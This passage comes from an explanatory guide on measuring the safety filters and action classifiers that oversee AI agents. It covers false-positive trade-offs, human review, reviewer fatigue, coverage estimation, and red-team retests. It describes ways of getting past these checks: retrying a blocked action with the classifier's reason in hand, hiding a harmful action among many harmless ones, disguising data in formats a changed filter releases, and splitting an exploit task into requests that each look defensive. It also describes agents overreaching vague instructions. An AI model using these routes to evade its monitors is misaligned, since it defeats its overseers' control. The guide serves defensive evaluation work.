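The careful check cleared about 95% of the false flags, but also about 11% of the real overreaching actions and 4% of the synthetic leaks that the fast check had caught. The miss rate for real overreaching actions rose from 6.6% to 17% (plausibly 9% to 30%), a difference of only five or six actions out of 52. Even so, the careful check cannot lower the miss rate, because it can only clear flags.

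This trade is better when dangerous actions are rarer. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the careful check prevents about 810 wrong blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile if letting through a dangerous action is less bad than about 780 wrong blocks. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the break-even point falls to about 80 wrong blocks.

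At the same rates, false alarms in the running example would fall from 9,990 a day to 470, and correct alarms from 950 to 844. Precision would rise from 8.7% to 64%, while coverage would fall from 95% to 84%.

A careful check can do better than a fast one because it reasons for longer or has more information, but extra information can also make it less accurate. Anthropic's classifier got worse at catching overreach when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on showing it the actions and the user's messages.

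Auto mode's most common mistake is to treat a vague request, such as "Clean up the PR", as permission for a dangerous action. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. When a request is truly ambiguous, asking the user can settle what they meant in a way that more reasoning can't.

### Giving the agent a reason

A false positive does much less damage if the agent can recover from it. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says that a false positive then leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds another path. A false alarm from auto mode's injection check is even less disruptive, because when a web page looks like an attack, the check only adds a warning before the agent reads the page.

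Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and a separate model reviews any action that would leave it. They give this illustration from use inside OpenAI:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
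| Stayed in the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing model | 720 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, users would have answered 720 prompts instead of 3. The reviewing model stopped 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. It also stopped 99.3% of three kinds of injection attack, but 90.2% when the test included every kind. Trębacz and colleagues think most of those extra misses weren't serious. They also warn that red-teamers found ways to mislead the reviewing model, and that the agent's actions inside the sandbox are never sent to it.

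If auto mode's agent recovered from four of every seven false blocks, as in the Codex example, the share of 100-action sessions in which a false block interrupts the user would fall from about 33% to 16%. This estimate assumes that errors are independent.

A compromised agent can also use the reason to work out what to change before it tries again. If a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier each time, three attempts would give it a 43% chance and twenty would give it 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier will often judge the same action the same way, but a system that allows retries still needs to limit them. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session.

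The number of denials doesn't show how many were correct, so someone has to label them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include a denial through errors alone.

### When a person's review pays

If a second model can't settle a case, a person may be able to. Suppose, as for the bank's public chatbot, that a miss is as bad as 200 wrong blocks, and that a perfect review costs half as much as a wrong block. For a reply with probability *p* of containing a leak, the expected costs are

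deliver: 200*p*

block: 1 − *p*

review: 0.5

Review has a lower expected loss than delivery when *p* is above 0.5/200, or 0.0025, and a lower expected loss than blocking when *p* is below 0.5. People should therefore review outputs with *p* between 0.0025 and 0.5, and the filter should decide the rest.

| Chance of a leak | Deliver | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.5 | Deliver |
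| 0.5% | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 | Review |
| 10% | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Review |
| 70% | 140 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Block |

In general, if a review costs c_R, a false negative costs c_FN and a false positive costs c_FP, the filter should escalate outputs whose probability of being a violation is between c_R / c_FN and 1 − c_R / c_FP. A team whose detector isn't calibrated has to convert its scores to true probabilities before using these limits.

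If reviewers can handle only some of the band, they should start with cases near the threshold the filter would use without reviewers, because review reduces the expected loss most there. At a 0.5% chance of a leak, either automatic decision has an expected loss of about 1, and review reduces it by about 0.5. Near the top of the band, at a 40% chance, blocking has an expected loss of 0.6, so review reduces it by only 0.1.

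Real reviewers make mistakes, and these shrink the band dramatically. If a reviewer recognises only 80% of leaks, the cost of review rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × 200*p*, because a fifth of the leaks still get out. Assuming that reviewers never block a harmless reply, the band becomes:

| Leaks that reviewers recognise | Review pays when the chance of a leak is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% to 50% |
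| 99% | 0.25% to 17% |
| 95% | 0.26% to 4.5% |
| 80% | 0.31% to 1.2% |

If a reply has a 10% chance of containing a leak, the filter should escalate it when the reviewer is perfect, but block it outright when the reviewer would miss one leak in five.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, include reviewers' mistakes in the same way. Their classifier predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. They treat a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, the system should therefore send a "safe" prediction for review when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance is above 33%.

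They also show when review makes decisions less accurate. On the cases their system sent to an expert, the classifier was already right 93% of the time. Simulated experts who were right 90% of the time reduced accuracy over all days from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. A team should therefore test its reviewers and its filter on the same doubtful cases before assuming the reviewers are better.

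### Holding an output or releasing it

A review prevents harm only if the application holds the output until the review is finished. If the application releases the output first, a reviewer can still detect a leak, and the bank can warn the customer or change an account number, but the wrong person has already seen the data. As in shadow mode, the 950 harmful outputs that the filter flags each day would still get through, even if reviewers later recognised every one. A team that reviews after release should count those outputs as detected, not prevented.

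The same choice arises with automated checks when an application streams its replies, showing each part as the model writes it. By default, Amazon's Bedrock holds back each part until the filter has scanned it, but developers can choose an asynchronous mode that doesn't wait, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes the guarantee from releasing first as "the bad thing is shown, then withdrawn". Even a brief appearance gives someone time to read a phone number or take a screenshot.

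An automated scan may delay a reply by a second, but human review can delay it by minutes or hours. That delay is often acceptable for a payment or a letter, but too long for a customer in a chat. In a chat, the bank might send the reply with the suspicious number masked, then reveal the number if a reviewer approves. Releasing output before it is reviewed is reasonable when the harm is small or easy to undo. This approach worked badly in Meta's cross-check program, where reviews took days.

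### The workload

The filter in the running example flags 10,940 outputs a day. At one minute each, reviewing them takes 182 hours, or about 23 people working eight hours without a break. They would be busy 99% of the time, so the team would need more than 23 people to avoid a backlog after any unusually busy hour.

A minute per item is realistic for short replies. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) reports that clinicians searching for personal details reviewed about 18,000 words an hour, or 300 a minute. One person working alone found 81% of the details, and two working together found 94%. More recently, *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* describes using language models to recheck 2,066 clinical notes that people had marked as anonymous, and reports overlooked personal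 data in 65 of them.

The filter makes the job of the bank's reviewers easier by pointing to the suspicious number, but they still have to work out whose it is. If they recognise 80% of the 950 harmful outputs that the filter caught, they will stop 760, and coverage will fall from 95% to 76%. If two people working together recognise 94%, coverage will be 89%, but the bank will need twice as many reviewers.

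The table compares four ways of handling a day's flags. It assumes that a careful automated check would perform the same as auto mode's did, that people recognise 80% of harmful outputs and never block harmless ones, and that each review counts half as much as wrongly blocking an output.

| What happens to flagged outputs | Harmful outputs stopped | Wrong blocks | Hours of review | Total cost if a miss equals 200 wrong blocks | Total cost if a miss equals 4 |
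|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block them all | 950 | 9,990 | 0 | 19,990 | 10,190 |
| Careful automated check | 844 | 470 | 0 | 31,670 | 1,094 |
| People review them all | 760 | 0 | 182 | 53,470 | 6,430 |
| Careful check, then people | 675 | 0 | 22 | 65,657 | 1,957 |

When missing one harmful output is as bad as 200 wrong blocks, blocking everything gives the lowest total loss, even though more than nine blocks in ten are mistakes. The careful check gives by far the lowest loss when a miss is only as bad as 4 wrong blocks. Human review isn't the best option in either case. Reviewers would have to recognise about 97.6% of the harmful outputs to do better than blocking everything when a miss is as bad as 200 wrong blocks.

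Adding a careful check before human review cuts the reviewers' work from 182 hours to 22, but coverage falls to 68% because both the check and the reviewers clear some harmful outputs. The team could recover some of that coverage by lowering the filter's threshold, since the careful check would clear most of the extra false alarms.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

An 80% recognition rate would be far too optimistic for programmers who approve an agent's commands while they work. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research company for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran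 nothing dangerous.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they blocked.

Auto mode and the testers agreed on stopping 137 commands. If the testers could overrule auto mode's blocks, only those 137 would remain blocked, and coverage would fall from 89% to 13%. If either could block a command, together they would stop 943, or 90%, only slightly more than auto mode stops alone.

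The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people and don't track how the same people changed as they tired. Testers with longer sessions may also have differed in other ways.

The experiment probably understates how carefully people protect their own work, since the testers weren't risking real projects. Anthropic also published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default, and didn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked. Still, these limitations would need to have a very large effect to account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

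Data from ordinary use show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so some of the difference may come from who uses each mode and for what.

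Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts a task. A plan appears once, at a natural pause, and affects whether the user gets what they wanted, while a permission prompt interrupts the work, often over a command the user doesn't care about.

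Asking people to review plans may therefore use their attention better, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approving every action. The 39% doesn't measure how well people catch danger, since many users surely reject a plan because they want a different feature. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. But an agent can depart from its plan, so its actions still need an automated check after the plan is reviewed.

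### Dedicated reviewers and rare harm

A dedicated reviewer has a different job from an interrupted programmer, who wants the command to run because approving it finishes the task sooner. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, has the expertise to make the decision, and won't be punished for working slowly. The 13.6% figure is a poor basis for predicting how a trained privacy team would perform.

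But trained people also miss things that seldom appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons or tumours. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that nothing was there, although their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. Small studies reported the largest effects, so the average is probably too high, but nearly any new study should find an effect in the same direction.

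*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites real-world miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures can't be transferred to an output filter, because reading flagged text isn't the same as searching an X-ray. But a reviewer in the running example faces a similar situation, since only 8.7% of the flagged outputs are harmful. Raising the filter's precision would shorten the queue and make harmful items less surprising to reviewers.

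If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the share of actions that went to the reviewer:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
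|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in Turan's simulation. He assumed the fatigue curve, labelled the actions himself, and used three language-model personas as annotators to measure disagreement about the labels. He thought a person should approve or block about two thirds of the actions, a far larger share than in ordinary work. The percentages are therefore no guide for a real team. The simulation still shows how fatigue can make a longer queue less safe, and Anthropic's testers give some evidence that attention does decline.

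An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, where fatigue began after 25 reviews, a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that escalated 26% stopped the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions, then began to let it through too.

### Keeping the queue short

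The team can limit the queue by raising the threshold for review when reviewers are busy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule for a language model that passes uncertain questions to a limited number of experts. Each new case takes an expert's time and delays the cases behind it, so the system should send a case only if the expected damage from the model's error outweighs the time and the delay combined.

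For the bank, suppose each review carries a penalty of 0.5, plus 0.01 for each case already waiting. With an empty queue, perfect reviewers should take cases with a leak probability between 0.25% and 50%. With 30 cases waiting, the penalty rises to 0.8 and the range narrows to between 0.4% and 20%. With 50 waiting, a review carries the same penalty as a wrong block, so the filter should decide every case until the queue shortens.

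The bank should decide in advance what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. If the system released such cases automatically, an attacker could flood the queue and wait. The system should block unreviewed cases when the possible harm is serious, and can release them when it is minor.

Saketos and colleagues also point out that a system gets the right answer only for cases it sends to an expert. If it wrongly classifies some kind of question early on as one it can handle, it stops sending those questions and never gets the answers that would reveal the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the worst plausible accuracy until it has enough reviewed cases. A team can get much of the same protection by sending reviewers a small random sample of the cases the filter would normally decide alone.

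The simplest way to shorten the review queue for agents is to ask fewer, better questions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical piece of work, then showing the reviewer all its changes together. That works for edits a person can undo, but a payment or deletion needs its own review before it happens. They also recommend breaks, shifts and task rotation for reviewers. These precautions are sensible, but they are based on earlier research and the paper doesn't test them together.

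### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding images of guns and explosives to X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot a fake learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores are too low have to retrain. A team can test a filter's reviewers the same way by adding invented leaks to the queue, marked so that the system never sends them to a customer.

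Planted cases may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers added trials that always contained one and told the students the answer afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in ordinary trials without raising many more false alarms. In a second experiment with two possible letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter had appeared in the added trials. If a bank plants only card numbers, its reviewers may not get better at noticing names.

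That benefit came from planting cases in one of every six trials. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planting cases didn't make breast screening more sensitive than having two people read each image, though double reading is a demanding comparison because it needs twice the staff.

Planting cases to measure reviewers takes much less effort. If one in every hundred outputs is planted, a reviewer who reads 480 outputs a day would see about 100 planted ones a month. If they caught 90, their true recognition rate would plausibly be between 83% and 94%. A month of results is therefore enough to identify a reviewer who misses a third of the leaks, but not to detect a difference of a few percentage points between colleagues.

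The team should tell reviewers the answer to planted cases but be careful about giving feedback on other cases. Caruso and colleagues found that people were more inclined to answer "nothing there" in studies where they learned the correct answer after every trial, probably because it was nearly always "nothing there".

Between planted cases, the team can watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to look good on the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast decisions look bad can wait before clicking. A missed planted case is better evidence that attention has slipped, and the team should first respond by giving the reviewer a break or a different task.

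### Choosing between a model, a person and a block

A second model suits cases where the text contains everything needed for the decision, there are too many cases for people to read, and the team can accept some extra misses. A person is useful when the decision depends on something outside the text, the output can wait, and there are few enough cases to read properly. If neither check can keep coverage above the required minimum, the filter should block the output.

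The bank requires 99% coverage for payments triggered by planted text and 97% for another customer's data. Auto mode's careful check wrongly cleared 4% of the synthetic leaks it received, so a check like it would fall short of both requirements even if the filter in front of it caught everything. Reviewers who recognise 80% or 94% of leaks would also fall short of both.

| Flagged item | What happens next | If no answer comes in time |
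|---|---|---|
| Payment that planted text may have triggered | Block it and offer the customer the bank's ordinary payment form | The payment doesn't happen |
| Account number that may belong to someone else | Mask it while software checks whether it belongs to the logged-in customer | The number stays masked |
| Customer's own card number | A second model decides whether to mask it | Show the reply |
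| Letter to a solicitor about a deceased customer's account | Hold it for a trained reviewer | The letter stays on hold and a supervisor gets an alert |

The bank keeps the block on payments, but a customer who really wanted to make one only has to spend a minute filling in the form. Text planted in an email can't fill it in for them. For account numbers, the bank checks its own records, so reviewers don't have to guess. Neither solution requires anyone to read thousands of alarms.

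Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its testers' poor results. The advice is consistent with the experiment if the reviewer knows the system, sees only a few such changes and has time to study each one. Showing the reviewer every routine command as well would use up the attention that the dangerous ones need.

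## Showing that coverage has held

The bank has now corrected a rule, moved its thresholds, exempted its helpline number and added a second check, and customers see far fewer wrong blocks. Any of those changes could also have let leaks through. To find out, the team has to look for harmful outputs the filter missed, which takes much more work than counting false alarms.

### Fewer complaints and better precision

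Suppose a change to the filter in the running example halves its false alarms, from 9,990 a day to 4,995, but cuts its coverage from 95% to 60%. Customers complain about half as often, and precision rises from 8.7% to 10.7%, but misses rise from 50 a day to 400. Neither complaints nor precision would reveal the increase, because complaints come from people whose harmless answers were blocked, and precision is calculated only from flagged items.

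The number of alarms isn't a much better warning of lost coverage. If coverage fell from 95% to 50% and nothing else changed, the filter would raise 10,490 alarms a day instead of 10,940, a 4% drop that could easily be normal daily variation.

Zafar and Nowaczyk found in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that PII detectors can lose coverage in this way when people write carelessly. They generated texts containing invented personal details, 100 of them tidy and 560 with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or a mixture of languages. They ran three detectors on both sets: Presidio, the small language model Qwen2.5-3B, and spaCy, an open-source tagger that they scored only on names and places.

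| Detector | Precision, tidy text | Precision, messy text | Coverage, tidy text | Coverage, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 67.8% | 67.6% | 85.3% | 70.6% |
| Presidio | 75.5% | 74.4% | 89.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 78.7% |

Qwen's flags were 92% correct on both sets, but it missed 21% of the personal details in the messy texts, compared with 8% in the other set. Someone who checked only the flags would not have seen this drop in coverage.

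In some of those misses, the detector found the detail but labeled it wrongly. The study counts a detail as found only if the detector also labels its type correctly, and Qwen often labeled a card number as a Social Security number or included a city in a street address. A filter that masks everything it finds would have hidden both. The messy texts also come from just 56 templates, and Qwen2.5-3B is far weaker than current models, so the coverage figures are a poor guide to how a modern filter would perform. Still, all three detectors lost much more coverage than precision.

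### Reading a random sample of what passed

The obvious check is to read some of the outputs that the filter let through. If a share *q* of them is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

so a clean sample of *n* outputs leaves room for a harmful share of about 3/*n*. (The 4/*n* limit for false alarms comes from a two-sided interval. Here the team only wants to know how bad things could be, so it can use the one-sided limit.)

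The filter in the running example lets 989,060 outputs through each day. If people read 1,000 of them and find no harm, the true share could still be 0.3%, or about 2,970 harmful outputs a day. The filter catches 950, so its coverage could be as low as

950 / (950 + 2,970) ≈ 24%

The team should also expect a clean sample whether or not the filter works. With 50 misses a day, one passed output in about 19,800 is harmful, and 95% of such samples would be clean. With 500 misses a day, about 60% would still be clean.

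To show that coverage is at least 90%, people would have to read about 28,100 passed outputs without finding a miss. At a minute each, that would take roughly 470 hours. A filter with 95% coverage would still fail this test about three times in four, because the sample would contain at least one of its misses.

Reading a random sample of outputs works better when harm is common. A small random sample is worth keeping in any case, because it can turn up a kind of harm that nobody thought to put in a test set.

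### Sampling by score

Harmful outputs that slip past a filter often score just below its threshold, so the team can find more of them by reading more of the high scores. This is stratified sampling. Suppose the filter acts at 0.5 and people read 3,010 of the outputs that scored lower, with invented results:

| Score | Outputs passed | Outputs read | Harmful ones found | Estimated misses | Misses could be as high as |
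|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 9,060 | 1,510 | 6 | 36 | 71 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 80,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Below 0.05 | 900,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 5,400 |

People read one in six of the outputs in the top band, so each harmful one they find there stands for six. In general,

estimated misses = Σ *N*ₕ × (*k*ₕ / *n*ₕ)

where *N*ₕ is the number of passed outputs in a band, *n*ₕ is the number people read and *k*ₕ is the number they find harmful. The weights matter a great deal. Without them, the team would apply 6 harmful outputs in 3,010 to all passed traffic and report about 1,970 misses a day instead of 36.

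The estimate of 36 misses would put coverage at about 96%. But the bottom band could still contain 5,400 misses, and finding a single harmful output there would add 1,800 to the estimate. Sampling by score therefore gives a good count of harmful outputs that score just below the threshold, but a poor count of those with very low scores. A team that relies on it is assuming that the latter are rare. They weren't rare for the injection detectors that Biswas tested, where the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave attacks planted in documents an average score of 0.09.

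When a team has only raised a threshold, every newly missed output scores between the old threshold and the new one, so the team can estimate the added misses by sampling that range. Suppose moving from 0.5 to 0.6 releases 3,000 more outputs a day. If reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 and find five harmful ones, the change adds about 15 misses a day, or plausibly as many as 32. This estimate excludes harmful outputs that the filter was already missing.

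### Using a second detector

A second detector can search the outputs that the filter scored low and that people don't have time to read. Suppose the team runs one on all traffic and has people label what it flags. They find 800 harmful outputs, and the filter had already caught 760 of them. The other 40 are misses that the team can now examine.

The overlap also gives an estimate of coverage. If the two detectors are independent, the filter should catch the same share of the second detector's harmful outputs as of all harmful outputs. Writing *a* for the number the filter catches, *b* for the second detector's number and *m* for the number that both catch,

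coverage of the filter ≈ *m* / *b*

total harmful outputs ≈ *ab* / *m*

In this example, coverage is 760/800, or 95%, and the total is 950 × 800/760, or 1,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the second detector flags 2,000 of the outputs that the first detector passed, people can read them all in about 33 hours. They also need to label all or a sample of the outputs that both detectors flagged.

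The estimate fails when both detectors miss the same harmful outputs. Suppose another 200 outputs a day contain account numbers spelled out in words, which neither detector recognises. The real total is then 1,200 and the filter's coverage is 79%, but the formula still gives 95%.

Two detectors can miss the same things because they share a component. By default, Presidio uses spaCy to find names and places. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests on messy texts, each tool found 95.1% of names and 45.7% of places. If they found the same places, as seems likely, a team that assumed the tools were independent and estimated coverage from their overlap would have put their coverage of places near 100%.

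Rules and language models make a better pair because they often make different mistakes. Presidio missed email addresses written with "at" and "dot", and phone numbers with extensions. Qwen found every phone number but missed 14% of IP addresses, which Presidio always caught. But both did badly on places, partly because the study used invented town names such as "Kellieborough" that don't appear in any training data.

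Anthropic uses a second detector in production, the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues had Claude make after each reply. It takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and the company has used its findings to improve other classifiers. But a prompt that gets Claude to treat a harmful request as innocent may also get past the self-assessment, since the same model does both.

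### Running both filters on the same harmful items

To compare a new filter with the old one, the team doesn't need to know how much harm is in live traffic. It can run both on the same set of known harmful items and look at the items on which they differ. Suppose the set has 500 items:

| | New filter catches | New filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter catches | 463 | 12 | 475 |
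| Old filter misses | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 470 | 30 | 500 |

Coverage has fallen from 95% to 94%. The new filter lost 12 items and gained 7, a net loss of 5 items or 1 percentage point. With *L* for the losses, *G* for the gains and *n* for the number of items, the one-sided 95% limit on the true loss is

(*L* − *G*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²/*n*) / *n*

which gives 1.0 + 1.4, or about 2.4 points. The team compares this limit with a margin, the largest loss it is willing to accept. At a margin of 2 points the new filter fails, and at 3 points it passes. Medical researchers use the same design, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a gentler drug isn't much worse than the standard one.

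The team has to choose the margin before it sees the result, because after seeing 2.4 it could easily find reasons to set the margin at 3. It can start by deciding how many wrong blocks are as bad as one miss. If the new filter prevents 4,990 wrong blocks a day and a miss is as bad as 200 of them, the benefit and harm are equal at about 25 extra misses a day, or 2.5 points of coverage. A team that wants a clear benefit would choose a smaller margin, perhaps 2 points, and reject this filter.

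Testing both filters on the same items makes the test much more sensitive. If the team had tested them on separate sets of 500 items and found 95% and 94%, the upper limit on the loss in coverage would be about 3.4 points, because some of the difference could come from one set being harder.

The new filter should pass only if the data rule out a loss of coverage larger than the margin. Testing for a statistically significant difference instead is a common mistake, because with few enough items almost any filter would pass. For example, losing 12 items and gaining 7 isn't a significant difference (a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 36% of the time), so a careless report could say that the test "found no loss of coverage".

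If the two filters have equal coverage and disagree on about 4% of items, the team needs roughly 590 items for an 80% chance of passing a test with a 2-point margin, and about 2,350 for a 1-point margin. Few teams have that many real examples of a serious harm, so they have to use synthetic ones, accept a wider margin or leave the filter alone for that category.

The way the team collects test items can also bias the test. If all 500 came from the old filter's alarms, the old filter would score 100% by construction, and the new one could at best match it. Including items from complaints, red-teaming and the second detector helps correct this.

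Small losses also add up. Five updates in a row could each lose 1 point and pass a 3-point margin, leaving coverage 5 points lower. The team should therefore compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one. Each version must also meet the coverage floor. The bank's floor for leaks of another customer's data is 97%, and the filter in the table falls below it, so it fails whatever the margin.

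People should read all 12 lost items too. If 10 of them are account numbers in German, the team has found a fault it can fix, and German-speaking customers have lost far more than 1 point of coverage.

### Attackers who know what changed

A fixed test set can't show what happens after attackers learn of a change. The bank's corrected rule releases numbers written like mortgage references. Nobody had a reason to disguise an account number that way before the change, so the 500 test items include no examples of it. An attacker who notices that references get through can ask the model to write account numbers in the same form.

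The team should therefore tell its red-teamers exactly what it changed, let them see which attempts the filter blocks, and give them as much time as they had with the old version. They may find only one or two ways through each version, which is too few to rank the versions, as with Anthropic's rebuilt weapons filter. How each attack works is often more useful than the count, because an attack that works only because of the change shows where the filter lost coverage.

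Apollo Research retested Claude Code's auto mode after Anthropic had strengthened its classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. A paired comparison on unseen attacks showed that the classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

This fits the overall fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 unseen attacks, the new one would catch 60 of them but miss about 18 of the other 880, leaving about 78 misses, or 7.8%. The shared attacks, which Anthropic could study, probably bring the average down to 7%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were built to find the classifier's weaknesses, so 7% isn't its miss rate on real traffic.

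The comparison used the same unseen attacks on both versions, so it doesn't measure the effect of attacks designed to evade the new one. Anthropic also didn't report how the update affected harmless actions, so some of the added coverage may have come from blocking more actions overall.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack Claude Fable 5.1, which lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. The testers, who could adapt their attacks as they went, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. They got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone but reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit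 after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

Fable 5.1's filter allowed each of those pieces, as does Anthropic's written policy. None of them is therefore a miss when counted by request, even though four attacks succeeded when counted by task. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help. That is plausible for well-known flaws, but a team that relies on this argument should test it by giving the weaker model the same task without help.

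Other testers found less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, a security startup, ran an automated attack with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With only 100 harmful questions, the true success rate on such questions could still be as high as about 3%.

Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, which can go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked and try something else. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5 in this test.

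### Anthropic's 85% and 60%

Companies that loosen a filter usually publish the drop in interventions, because customers notice interventions. Axios quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. Customers have much less reason to leave when the filter misses a request it should have blocked.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced about 85% fewer biology fallbacks on Fable 5 but gave no coverage figure. It said only that the retrained classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. It had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.

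An 85% drop in flagged requests is compatible with almost any coverage. Suppose the old classifier sent 100,000 biology requests a week to the weaker model, and 50 of them came from people who meant harm. The new one sends 15,000, which could include all 50 or none of them. "Generally" could mean 99% or 80%, and that difference matters a great deal when the requests are for help with biological weapons. The expert review and retraining are reasons to think that Anthropic took care, but they don't measure coverage.

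The meaning of the 85% also changed between announcements. In August, it covered all biology fallbacks. In September, Anthropic said the classifier fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September figure is a clearer measure of false positives because it excludes correct blocks, but neither figure covers misses.

The September announcement says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards block "60% fewer false positives" and that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. If both figures were exact and covered the same traffic, correct blocks would have fallen by 60% too. This could happen without Fable 5.1 missing more attacks, because it now permits some searches for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 was meant to block. Correct blocks may also be too rare for a change in their number to affect a rounded total.

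Anthropic published much more evidence about coverage for this change than it did in the August biology announcement. That evidence includes the outside attacks and Fable 5.1's perfect score on Anthropic's main set of harmful requests, though that set was probably too easy to reveal a small loss. A separate set of requests to find flaws in compiled programs was harder, since the filter on Claude Sonnet 5 missed some of them. Together, these tests make a large loss of coverage in cybersecurity unlikely, but they can't rule out a loss of a few points.

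The US government also retested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June, after Amazon researchers found a way past them. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is valuable, but without figures nobody else can tell how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

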